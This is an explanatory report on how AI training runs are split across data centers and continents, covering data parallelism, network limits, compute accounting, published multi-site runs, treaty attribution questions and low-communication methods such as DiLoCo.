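# AI Training Runs Spread Across Data Centers and Continents

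## What it means to split a training run

Multi-site training produces a single AI model using chips in more than one data center. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Each has billions of parameters, the numbers that determine what text the model produces in response to its input. Developers find good values for the parameters by training, a computation that can occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Here, a *training run* means the whole computation that produces one model's parameters, whether the developer does it in one stage or several.

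For years, all the chips used in a large training run were in one data center. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) describe two newer approaches in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. Large companies have connected several data centers to train one model, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. A few startups have trained models of around 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. The large companies split runs mainly to get enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest runs of mid-2025 drew well above 100 megawatts, roughly the demand of 80,000 households, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. That much power is easier to find across several counties or states than at one site, as the AI news site Transformer points out in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*.

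### One training step

Text enters a run as tokens, fragments of words that average about four characters in English. A step starts with a batch, the set of tokens the model processes before any parameter changes. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives one to ten million tokens as the typical size and measures batches in copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. A batch for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, held about 3.2 million tokens, or about 26 copies.

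In the forward pass, the model assigns probabilities to the next token at every position in the batch, and a formula condenses its errors into one number, the loss. The backward pass then works out, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The list of these sensitivities is the gradient, and it has as many entries as the model has parameters. Last comes the parameter update, which in its simplest form is

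new parameters = old parameters − (step size × gradient).

A run over one trillion tokens with batches of 4 million takes 250,000 such steps. They have to happen in order, because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. A developer with two buildings can divide the work inside each step between them, but cannot run the first half of the steps in one while the second half runs in the other.

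Training a large model has to be split across many chips. Avesani and colleagues estimate that one chip would need more than three years to train a model of only 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Memory is an even tighter limit. A model of 100 billion parameters fills 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and training it takes four to ten times as much, while the best chips hold tens or at most hundreds of gigabytes.

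### Data parallelism and the all-reduce

The usual way to spread a step over distant machines is *data parallelism*. Each *worker*, a group of chips that holds its own copy of the model, takes a different share of the batch and computes a gradient from that share alone. The workers then average their gradients. With K workers,

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K,

and every worker applies the same g to its own copy. The loss on a batch is itself an average over tokens, so with equal shares this g matches (up to rounding) the gradient that one enormous machine would have computed from the whole batch. Without the exchange, the copies would drift apart and the developer would end up with K separately trained models, each of which had seen a fraction of the data. Training is *synchronous* when all workers combine their results before any of them takes the next step. In standard data parallelism that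 happens at every step, as *Pseudo-Asynchronous Local SGD* (2025) explains.

The operation that leaves every worker holding the average is an *all-reduce*. Take a model of 10 billion parameters and eight workers. At two bytes per entry, the gradient is 20 gigabytes. If each worker sent its gradient to the seven others, it would send 140 gigabytes per step. Engineers avoid this by arranging the workers in a ring. Each cuts its gradient into eight pieces and passes them along piece by piece, and each neighbor adds its own numbers, until every worker holds one finished piece. A second lap hands the finished pieces round. Each worker now sends

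2 × (K − 1)/K × (size of the gradient),

which comes to 35 gigabytes. With more workers the figure creeps up toward 40 and stops there. But no number of extra workers brings it down, and it recurs at every step. Some systems use four bytes per entry and so double the traffic; *The Big Send-off* (2025) gives 4 gigabytes of gradient for a model of 1 billion parameters on that basis.

### Why one building was the natural place

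*Bandwidth* is how much data a link carries per second, and *latency* is how long a signal takes to cross it. Inside a data center, links run at hundreds of gigabits per second. Each worker in the example could send its 35 gigabytes over a single 400-gigabit-per-second link in 0.7 seconds. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second home or office connection, that would take 280 seconds. The chips could then compute for a few seconds before the next exchange.

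*Compute utilization* is the share of time that workers spend computing rather than waiting. Kryś and colleagues give an example with 4 seconds of computing per step. If the exchange takes 1 second, utilization is 80 percent. If it takes 60 seconds over the public internet, utilization drops to 4/64, or 6.25 percent.

A more general rule comes from How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, an online textbook chapter. It allows for the fact that chips can send the first finished parts of the gradient while they compute the rest. Let N be the number of parameters, b the tokens per chip in each step, S the chip's speed in operations per second and W its bandwidth in bytes per second, counting both directions. The backward pass takes 4Nb/S seconds and the all-reduce about 4N/W seconds. The exchange hides behind the computing as long as the first exceeds the second,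 that is, when

b > S/W.

The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the model, because a bigger model increases computing and traffic in the same proportion. For Google's TPU v5p chip on its fast local links, the threshold is about 2,550 tokens per chip, which is easy to meet. With a connection of 1 gigabit per second each way, it rises to about 1.8 million tokens per chip, so a whole batch would keep only a few chips busy. Larger batches would keep more chips busy, but with diminishing returns, because beyond some point extra tokens hardly improve the gradient.

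Latency is a separate problem, and it is harder to reduce by spending money. Signals in optical fiber travel at two-thirds of the speed of light, so 1,000 kilometers adds about 5 milliseconds each way. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that every intermediate connection adds a further fixed delay. A few milliseconds hardly matter when there is one large transfer per step, but they matter a great deal when the chips exchange data many times within a step, which happens once the model itself no longer fits in one place.

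Developers have two main ways of splitting the model. In *pipeline parallelism*, each machine holds several consecutive layers (the model's successive stages of calculation) and passes its intermediate results to the next machine. GPT-3 had 96 layers, so eight chips could hold twelve each. *Tensor parallelism* splits the layers themselves, so that several chips share each multiplication of large tables of numbers. For a small model on eight chips, Avesani and colleagues find that tensor parallelism requires a 50-megabyte all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass, while data parallelism requires a 256-megabyte all-reduce per parameter update. A tensor-parallel group spread over 1,000 kilometers would spend more time waiting for signals to travel between chips, even at the speed of light, than computing.

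Large runs therefore combine the methods. They normally use tensor parallelism among chips in the same server, and pipeline and data parallelism across servers. Runs that span several sites usually use data parallelism between them, with a complete copy of the model at each site.

### Counting the compute

The standard measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP. (Chip speed is in FLOP per second, a different quantity with a confusingly similar name.) For most language models a short formula comes close:

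C = 6ND,

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin, which *CWM* (2025) sets out. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, since it computes gradients for both the parameters and the intermediate results, and adds 4N. For 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens,

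C = 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, would finish a training run of 6 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP) in about 34 hours. Training Meta's LLaMA-3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens takes about a hundred times as much computation, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Frontier runs*, those among the largest of their time, use even more.

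In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only those. The formula omits the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of text the model handles at once. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the usual reference for the formula, treats that work as small when the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) exceeds one twelfth of the text length. The European Commission (2025) recommends 6ND in its guidelines under the EU's AI Act, but its version of this condition uses the number of parameters instead of the width. Practically any language model meets that much weaker condition, so the guidelines may give too low a count for long texts, though they allow developers a 30 percent margin of error.

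The formula does not include location. Training the same model on the same tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP whether the chips are in one data center or spread across three continents, but poor network links make the run take longer.

### Degrees of dispersion

A *site* is one data center campus, and a *multi-site run* uses two or more. The distances below are illustrative, and the delays cover only light's travel time through a straight fiber, excluding any delay from equipment along the way.

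| Chips spread over | Typical distance | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Several buildings of one campus | 2 km | 0.01 ms |
| Several campuses close together | 50 km | 0.25 ms |
| Several regions of one country | 1,000–4,000 km | 5–20 ms |
| Several countries | from a few dozen km | from about 0.1 ms |
| Several continents | 6,000–15,000 km | 30–75 ms |

The fourth row breaks the order because a border is a legal boundary and doesn't affect how network equipment works. A run split between Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor, across a strait, would involve two national governments but only a fraction of a millisecond of network delay, while a run split between Virginia and Oregon would span more than 3,000 kilometers under one national government. Engineering difficulty depends on distance and bandwidth, so it is a poor guide to how many countries a run involves.

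Kryś and colleagues sort training runs by how many locations they use and how many parties control the chips. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used one location and one party's chips. GPT-4.5 used many locations under one coordinator, and INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model from the startup Prime Intellect, used many locations and many contributors. A company's run can be hard to classify because neither OpenAI nor Google has published the distances between the sites it used.

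### Cross-border runs and offshore runs

A *cross-border run* uses chips in two or more states. An *offshore run* takes place wholly in one state, for a developer based in another. People easily confuse the two because both involve a foreign data center, but they have little in common technically. An offshore run can take place in a single hall with the fastest links available, so it doesn't need the methods for training over long distances. Only the developer's remote login has to cross the border.

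Chinese companies' use of data centers in Southeast Asia is the most prominent current example. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* ("The risk for Chinese companies using Southeast Asian computing power is rising"), an article from the Chinese magazine Caijing carried by the news site Wallstreetcn, says these companies commonly train models abroad and serve users from chips at home. It also reports an allegation by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its models on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. If a whole run took place there, it was an offshore run. If Moonshot did a later stage of the same run in China, it was a cross-border run, but an undemanding one because the parameters had to be moved only once. In November 2026 the US government began requiring export licenses for advanced chips bound for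 Thailand and four other countries to stop Chinese developers from using them remotely, according to *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026).

### Why a treaty has to settle whose run it is

Several proposals for an international agreement on AI would cap the compute of a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight and finds four with a definite ceiling, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest is the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires reporting and approval above 10²². The 10-billion-parameter example would need approval. Under the draft, each state would promise not to conduct a forbidden run itself and not to permit one by "any entity within its jurisdiction". This is clear enough for a company that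 trains at home, but in an offshore run the developer is within one state's jurisdiction and the data center within another's, and each government could expect the other to file the report. If two states each hosted half of a run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, each half would be 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is under the ban, although the whole run breaks it. Negotiators therefore have to decide which state adds up the compute and answers for the total. Assigning a run, or a share of its compute, to a state is called *attribution*.

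## Synchronous training across one company's data centers

Two distant sites can share a training run only if they stay synchronized. Google has done this since at least 2023, when it trained Gemini Ultra in several of its data centers at once. It used synchronous data parallelism between groups of chips, over a private network fast enough that the chips didn't spend most of their time waiting. OpenAI and Microsoft have since moved toward the same approach but have published less about what they trained with it.

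### Averaging in two stages

Google's open model Gemma is a small example with published numbers. *Gemma* (2024) describes chips grouped in pods of 256, with fast links inside each pod. The 7-billion-parameter version used 16 pods, or 4,096 chips. Each copy of the model was split across 16 chips, so every pod held 16 copies and the whole run had 256. Each copy stayed within one pod, so only gradients had to travel between pods over the slower data-center network. Google doesn't say that the pods were in separate buildings, but the same arrangement would work if they were in separate cities.

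The usual way to average gradients over such a network is a *hierarchical all-reduce*, which Nvidia explains in a post on training across data centers. Take the 10-billion-parameter model again, with its 20-gigabyte gradient and eight workers, and put four of the workers at each of two sites. The exchange then has three steps:

1. Inside each site, the four workers add up their gradients piece by piece, until each one holds the site's total for a quarter of the parameters (5 gigabytes).
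2. Each worker swaps its quarter with the worker at the other site that holds the same quarter, and both add the two together.
3. Inside each site, the workers pass the finished quarters around until everyone has the full result.

Only the second step uses the long link, sending 20 gigabytes in each direction. With a single ring through all eight workers, 35 gigabytes would cross each way, and one worker on each side would have to send all of it. The hierarchical version divides the load among the workers at each site, so with 1,000 workers per site, each would send 20 megabytes over the long link. Nvidia's software splits this data into chunks and sends them while the chips are still computing, so much of the transfer adds no time.

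The sites still need their own fiber. According to *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, even a business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second with a 100-millisecond delay can deliver the gradient of only a 560-million-parameter model in a second. Frontier models are thousands of times larger.

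Synchronous training also makes every chip wait for the slowest transfer. One step can involve many millions of transfers, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), and a single late one can leave chips idle across the whole job. OpenAI's training networks have millions of links, and its engineers have seen several drop out briefly every minute. They now use a protocol called MRC that spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths within a supercomputer and stops using a bad path within microseconds. A long-distance connection between sites is likely to have far fewer paths, so a cut cable is harder to route around.

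### Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5

Gemini Ultra was the largest model Google announced in December 2023. The technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes training it on "a large fleet" of Google's TPUv4 chips in multiple data centers. Google's team used model parallelism inside each SuperPod of 4,096 chips and data parallelism between SuperPods. They found the latency and bandwidth of Google's network good enough for ordinary synchronous training. A single program directed the whole run.

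"Multiple data centers" could describe neighboring buildings on one campus, and the evidence that Gemini Ultra was trained at more than one site is a statement by Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. He told the trade publication DCD that Google had used "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", because a power failure at one site would not end the run and several sites together had room and electricity for more machines than one. He would not say how many locations there were, and the technical report doesn't give the number of chips, the distances or the countries.

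Much of the Gemini Team's engineering effort went into handling hardware failures, which become more frequent as the number of chips grows. Training software traditionally saves the model to storage at intervals and returns to the last saved version after a crash. The team instead kept several copies of the model's current state in the chips' memory and, after a failure, restored the lost copy from an intact one. Data parallelism makes this convenient because it requires several identical copies anyway. Goodput, the share of elapsed time that goes into useful new steps, rose from 85 to 97 percent for the largest job.

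The team also had to deal with silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong number without an error message. In synchronous training, the wrong number goes into the average and then into every copy of the model at every site. The team expected this to happen every week or two. They made the whole system deterministic, so repeating a computation on healthy hardware gives exactly the same result, and any difference exposes the faulty machine.

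Two years later Google published more about how it handles failures, but gave no more detail about where the chips were. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the Gemini Team used synchronous data-parallel training over several 8,960-chip pods of TPUv5p in multiple data centers. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Under the older method, each interruption meant waiting ten minutes or more for replacement machines, so three an hour would have wasted half the run. The new software pauses all the chips for tens of seconds while it drops the failed group, then continues training at about 97 percent of full speed until the missing chips return. Google's later method, Decoupled DiLoCo, reduces the time lost to these pauses by synchronizing the chips less strictly.

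To catch silent corruption, the software immediately repeated any step with suspicious results. It repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats turned out to involve faulty hardware, or roughly 1.5 corrupted steps in every 10,000. Engineers could now trace the corruption to a machine within minutes instead of hours.

The chips spent 93.4 percent of the run computing. About 4.5 percent of the steps were repeats or came from returning the model to an earlier state to fix a problem, so new steps took up roughly 89 percent of the time. Neither the 93.4 nor the 89 percent figure measures how much time Google lost to the distance between its data centers. The team attributes all of the remaining 6.6 percent to failures and reconfiguration, so the 93.4 percent presumably includes any time that chips spent waiting for gradients within a step.

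Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5 was trained in two to four buildings close together, perhaps all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio. If so, the run used several data centers but only one site, and no long-distance link. Epoch AI also guesses that the run used 2 to 20 pods, assuming it lasted 100 days and took 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and puts the power demand at 20 to 200 megawatts.

### GPT-4.5

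The evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on more than one cluster is a few sentences from its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, in a conversation that the company recorded and published. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, has transcribed parts of it. Tootoonchian says the team needed more compute than before, which "was not available as part of one cluster", so they "had to go to multicluster training". The software that had trained GPT-4 could not do this without changes, and Tootoonchian says the resulting system was at the edge of what his team could keep up with. For the next tenfold increase, he most wanted better fault tolerance.

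A cluster is a group of chips on one network, and a single campus can contain several. Kryś and colleagues nevertheless classify GPT-4.5 as a run over many locations. In the passages Lockwood transcribes, Tootoonchian doesn't say where the clusters were, how far apart, or whether they synchronized at every training step.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper Lockwood quotes in his notes on multicluster training, says a large synchronous job can occupy most of a data center, "or even multiple datacenters in the same grid". This describes large jobs in general, and "grid" is a loose term, since most of eastern North America shares one. Still, the remark fits a group of nearby data centers better than a run spread across the country.

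The completed runs show that Google and OpenAI have trained frontier models on more than one cluster, and that Google has done so at more than one site. They don't show that anyone has trained a frontier model synchronously over hundreds of kilometers, and the best public evidence that this would work comes from a test.

### Nvidia's test over 1,000 kilometers

In 2025 Nvidia measured how much distance slows training. Its engineers trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in an Oracle data center in Chicago, then on the same number split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. The split version ran at over 96 percent of the original speed. It used 49 percent of the chips' peak arithmetic speed for training, down from 51 percent in Chicago alone.

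A signal took 21 milliseconds to go from Chicago to Ashburn and back. Light would need only about 10 milliseconds in a straight fiber, so the cable probably followed a roundabout route, and equipment may have added delay. Latency estimates based on map distance therefore tend to be too low. At two bytes per parameter, this model's gradient is 680 gigabytes, but after the first stage of the hierarchical all-reduce, each of the 1,536 GPUs at a site has only about 0.44 gigabytes to send to the other site.

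The comparison isolates the effect of distance better than anything Google has published, because the model and the number of GPUs stayed the same. But it compares only speed. Nvidia doesn't report the number of training steps or the quality of the resulting model. It also omits the bandwidth of the link, which a company would need to know before copying the setup.

The 96 percent figure doesn't automatically apply to a frontier run either. Adding GPUs at each site wouldn't increase the traffic between sites, which depends on the size of the model. But unless the batch also grew, the GPUs would finish each step sooner, leaving less time to exchange data while they compute. A company with 50 times as many GPUs would need a much larger batch, a much faster link, or some of each.

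### Microsoft's Fairwater network

Microsoft has built for this purpose on a far larger scale. In November 2025 it announced that a dedicated network now connected its new Fairwater data center in Atlanta to another Fairwater site in Wisconsin, about 700 miles (1,130 kilometers) away according to GeekWire. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, sites in different states will work on a single training job, and the method it describes is synchronous data parallelism. Microsoft built the second site so far from the first because it could get land and power there.

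The network, which Microsoft calls the AI WAN (wide area network), runs partly on new fiber and partly on fiber the company had bought years earlier. In Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, Scott Guthrie, who runs its cloud business, writes that the company added over 120,000 miles of fiber across the US in a year. Earlier in 2025, he told a conference that the network could carry up to 400 terabits per second and linked data centers "around the world", according to Lockwood. The fiber and the Fairwater sites that Microsoft describes in detail are all in the US.

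At 400 terabits per second, the gradient of a model with 1 trillion parameters (16 terabits at two bytes each) would take 0.04 seconds to cross the network, which adds little to a training step of several seconds. Microsoft says it designed the network for models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. For 100 trillion, the same exchange would take 4 seconds, and the chips would have to do most of it while computing. These figures are rough because the 400 terabits per second is for the network in general, and Microsoft hasn't given the capacity between Wisconsin and Atlanta.

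The announcement also came before the Wisconsin end of the link was ready. Atlanta began operating in October 2025, but Microsoft (2026) dates the first startup activities in the Wisconsin building to April 2026 and full operation to June. No run can have used both Fairwater sites before that spring, though Atlanta could have worked with Microsoft's older supercomputers, which are on the same network.

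No named model is confirmed as trained across both sites, and Microsoft's announcements don't mention one. Fairwater is meant to train models for OpenAI, which wrote in May 2026 that it used its MRC protocol on the supercomputers that train its frontier models, both in Fairwater and in Abilene, Texas. It didn't mention a run that spanned sites. When the companies have said where they trained a particular model, they have named one place. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* states that the company trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene. Microsoft trained its own MAI-Base-1, a 2026 model with a trillion parameters, on 8,192 GPUs in what its technical report, quoted in Lockwood's *MAI-1*, calls one "logical cluster at one site". Lockwood thinks the site was probably in Arizona.

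When Microsoft announced the link, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, said companies would need to train across multiple regions, but "nobody's really run into that problem yet". A region in Microsoft's cloud is a group of data centers in one area. Microsoft built the systems on which OpenAI trained its earlier models, so Russinovich would presumably have known if GPT-4.5 had used several regions. His remark, made while promoting a product, is weak evidence that it did not, but the remark about a shared grid suggests the same.

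Satellite images and company disclosures allow rough estimates of the computing power involved. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the Atlanta site at the equivalent of 769,000 Nvidia H100 chips in July 2026, with 636 megawatts for computing equipment. Its *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts the Wisconsin site at 446,000 H100-equivalents and 369 megawatts. Together, the two sites have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The single campus at Abilene had just over 1 million by November, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Linking Atlanta and Wisconsin would therefore give OpenAI only about a fifth more computing power than it already has in one place, and would make the run more complicated.

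### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

The case for splitting a training run is stronger when the run needs more power than any single campus can yet supply. Epoch AI designed a run that would draw 10 gigawatts, about as much as all the Nvidia AI chips in operation at the end of 2024. It looked for gas power plants in the eastern US that stand idle much of the year and chose 23, from Illinois to Pennsylvania to Georgia, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Each plant would have a data center nearby, and 4,800 kilometers of fiber would connect the data centers in a ring. Together, the sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs.

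Each site takes a share of every batch in proportion to its computing power. Epoch AI's target is for the exchange of gradients to take no more than 5 percent as long as the computing, so that a 100-day run would lengthen by at most 5 days even if the two never overlapped. The design meets the target as follows:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 trillion, of which 4 trillion are active for each token | Assumption |
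| Training tokens | 2,000 trillion | 500 per active parameter |
| Training compute | about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 6 × active parameters × tokens |
| Batch | 1.1 billion tokens | Extrapolation from smaller runs |
| Number of steps | 1.8 million | Tokens ÷ batch |
| Computing time per step | 4.8 seconds | 100 days ÷ steps |
| Size of the gradient | 1.15 petabits | 72 trillion × 16 bits |
| Time to transmit it | 0.19 seconds | 6 petabits per second |
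| Travel time of the signal | 0.024 seconds | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds |
| Whole exchange | about 0.22 seconds | Sum of the last two |

Latency is a minor constraint. The signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the whole ring, and the switches at 23 sites add less than 1 millisecond. Bandwidth is a harder requirement, since six petabits per second is 15 times the capacity that Guthrie gave for Microsoft's network. The model's design increases the traffic because the sites have to exchange gradients for all 72 trillion parameters, although each token uses only 4 trillion. Relative to the amount of computing, the model needs 18 times the traffic of one that uses all its parameters for every token.

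However, bandwidth on land is cheap compared with chips. Epoch AI estimates that laying the fiber would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, for a total of $410 million. Building the data centers would cost about $90 billion and the servers another $150 billion, so the network adds less than 1 percent to construction costs and less than 0.2 percent to the combined cost of construction and servers.

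The batch size is the least certain number in the table. Epoch AI set it at 1.1 billion tokens, its estimate of the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches are no longer worthwhile. It extrapolated the estimate from published experiments in which the critical batch size rises with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens. The estimate is about 17 times the largest batch that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. If the true limit were a quarter of the estimate, each step would last only 1.2 seconds, and the same exchange would take 18 percent as long as the computing. Faster links, or overlapping the exchange with the computing, would recover some of the lost time. The design might then be less efficient than Epoch AI expects, but it would still work.

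The low cost also depends on staying on land. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic that Epoch AI mentions for comparison, can carry 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth of what each link in the design needs. Even if the ring could use all of MAREA's capacity, the exchange would take nearly 6 seconds per step, longer than the computing. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, it would take 0.08 seconds. So the ocean doesn't rule out synchronous training between continents, but for the largest models a company would have to lay new submarine cables or find a way to exchange much less data. On land, the calculations would be the same if some of the 23 power plants were in Canada.

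### Why companies still prefer one campus

Epoch AI considers this design feasible but doesn't expect companies to split runs this way until they have to. Every link between sites adds a possible point of failure. Engineers have to schedule work, save the model's state and synchronize its copies across all the sites. The company needs permits, workers and materials in many places. It also needs permission to lay fiber across state lines, which Epoch AI regards as a bigger obstacle than the cost of the fiber. The company also risks committing itself to a particular way of training. One campus can run any method that works across several sites, but a future method that requires much more communication might work only on one campus.

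The electricity grid, however, favors many smaller sites. In the US, a request to connect a load of more than 200 megawatts takes over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build lines and power stations for a single enormous customer that might go bankrupt, because several smaller ones would be easier to replace. Even the highest-capacity American transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. According to a study that Epoch AI cites, existing grids could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers whose operators agreed to reduce demand for about 22 hours a year. That spare capacity is spread over many places.

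Epoch AI therefore predicts that companies will first get as much power as they can at single sites, then turn to networks of sites for runs above 10 gigawatts. Construction so far is consistent with this prediction. Abilene had reached 824 megawatts by November 2026, and Epoch AI projects that Microsoft's Wisconsin campus alone will have more than 2,200 megawatts for its computing equipment in 2028, over twice what the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites had together in the summer of 2026.

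## Training with rare synchronization: DiLoCo and its successors

Google's multi-site runs and Nvidia's 1,000-kilometer test exchanged gradients at every step, which requires links that few organizations can afford. *Low-communication training* removes most of that traffic by having workers take many steps alone and exchange results rarely, or in compressed form. *DiLoCo*, short for Distributed Low-Communication (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), introduced the method that most later work builds on. A Google DeepMind team adapted it from federated learning, in which phones train a shared model on their owners' data and send back only the changes to its parameters.

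### One round of DiLoCo

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, K for the number of workers and H for the number of steps each worker takes alone. One round goes as follows:

1. All workers start from the same θ.
2. Worker i takes H ordinary training steps, the *inner steps*, on its own share of the data and ends with parameters θᵢ. The workers exchange nothing during this time.
3. Worker i computes its *pseudo-gradient*, the difference between its parameters before and after the inner steps: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
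4. The workers average their pseudo-gradients in a single all-reduce: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K) / K.
5. An *outer update* uses Δ to change θ, and every worker starts the next round from the result.

The team used AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, for the inner steps. It adapts each parameter's step size to that parameter's recent gradients. Each worker kept its own record of those gradients. Sharing the records as well would have tripled the traffic without improving the model much.

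The outer update treats Δ as if it were a gradient and adds Nesterov momentum, a running total m of past updates. In its usual form, with the settings the team chose, it is

m ← 0.9m + Δ

θ ← θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9m).

If a parameter starts at 1.00 and two workers move it to 0.90 and 0.94, their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, and the average, Δ, is 0.08. Subtracting Δ alone would give 0.92, the average of the two workers' values. With momentum, the first outer update subtracts 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.072), or about 0.106, which brings the parameter to 0.894, slightly past both workers' values. If every later round produced the same Δ, the updates would grow toward seven times Δ. If Δ kept changing sign, the updates would mostly cancel out. The team also tried plain averaging, which performed poorly.

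In synchronous training, the averaged gradient matches what a single machine would have computed. DiLoCo loses that guarantee when H exceeds 1, because the workers then compute gradients at different parameters. Δ is generally not the gradient of any function, so mathematics alone doesn't show that the method should produce a good model, and the evidence for it comes from experiments.

### The 2023 results

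The main experiment used a model of 150 million parameters. One worker trained it for 24,000 steps on web text, then eight workers each trained it for 64,000 more, in 128 rounds of 500 steps. The workers ran on machines with 16 Nvidia A100 chips each, and the machines were "not necessarily co-located in the same geographic region". The team compared models by perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

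| Method after the first 24,000 steps | Compute | Time | Exchange | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | none | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, synchronous | 8× | 1× | every step | 15.30 |
| Eight workers, DiLoCo | 8× | 1× | every 500 steps | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | none | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat synchronous training with 500 times less communication. But the same compute produced a better model when one worker took all the steps in sequence (last row). DiLoCo saved time but used compute less efficiently, which Douillard and colleagues list as a limitation. Increasing the number of workers from eight to 64 used eight times as much compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

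DiLoCo tolerated poor connections well. Exchanging results every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9 percent. Earlier methods of this kind had mostly exchanged results at least every 20 steps. Randomly discarding half of the pseudo-gradients raised perplexity by 2.1 percent, even with very different data on each worker.

These experiments were tiny. The main one took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6ND formula, roughly 25,000 times less than training LLaMA-3 70B, and the largest model the team tried had 400 million parameters.

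### How long an exchange takes

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses a simple estimate of the time an exchange takes over a slow link:

t = 2 × N × b / W,

where N is the number of parameters, b the number of bits sent for each and W the bandwidth in bits per second. The 2 is there because the data has to travel out and back, like the two laps of the ring all-reduce.

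A model with 10 billion parameters at 32 bits each takes up 320 gigabits. Transferring it twice over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes 640 seconds, and synchronous training does this at every step. Rounding the numbers to 8 bits cuts the time to 160 seconds. If the workers also exchange only once per 100 steps, the transfer time averages 1.6 seconds per step, 400 times less than the original 640.

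If each step takes c seconds of computing and the workers wait during the exchange, compute utilization is

Hc / (Hc + t).

If each step takes 4 seconds to compute, synchronous training with 32-bit numbers would keep the chips busy 0.6 percent of the time. Exchanging 8-bit numbers every 100 steps would raise this to 71 percent, and every 500 steps to 93 percent. INTELLECT-1, the 10-billion-parameter model trained across continents, exchanged 8-bit numbers every 100 steps.

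For much larger models trained over home connections, even these savings are not enough. Epoch AI considers the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. A single 32-bit exchange would take eight days, and the run's 235,000 steps would take about 5,000 years. Exchanging 4-bit numbers only once every 500 inner steps would cut the traffic 4,000-fold, but the exchanges would still take more than a year in total.

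### Streaming DiLoCo

The original DiLoCo sends little data on average, but it sends all of it at once. A link sits idle for 500 steps, then has to carry the whole model while every chip waits. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changed the exchange in several ways to fix this.

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronizes the fragments at different times. With two fragments and 100 inner steps, for example, the workers would exchange one at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each parameter still goes 100 steps between exchanges. A model with 24 layers has eight fragments, so the peak load on the link falls by a factor of eight.

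The workers also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged update arrives, each worker applies it to the older, synchronized copy of the fragment, then mixes the result with its current values. The update is slightly out of date by then, but in tests with a 500-million-parameter model, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 percent. The team recommends a delay of at most five steps and used one step in its main experiments.

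Finally, the workers send each entry of the pseudo-gradient as a 4-bit number, with one bit for the sign and three for a power of two. They add the received numbers at 32-bit precision to keep rounding errors from piling up. Such coarse rounding did not visibly reduce quality, but setting many entries to zero did. SparseLoCo, a later method for open networks, nevertheless sends only the largest entries.

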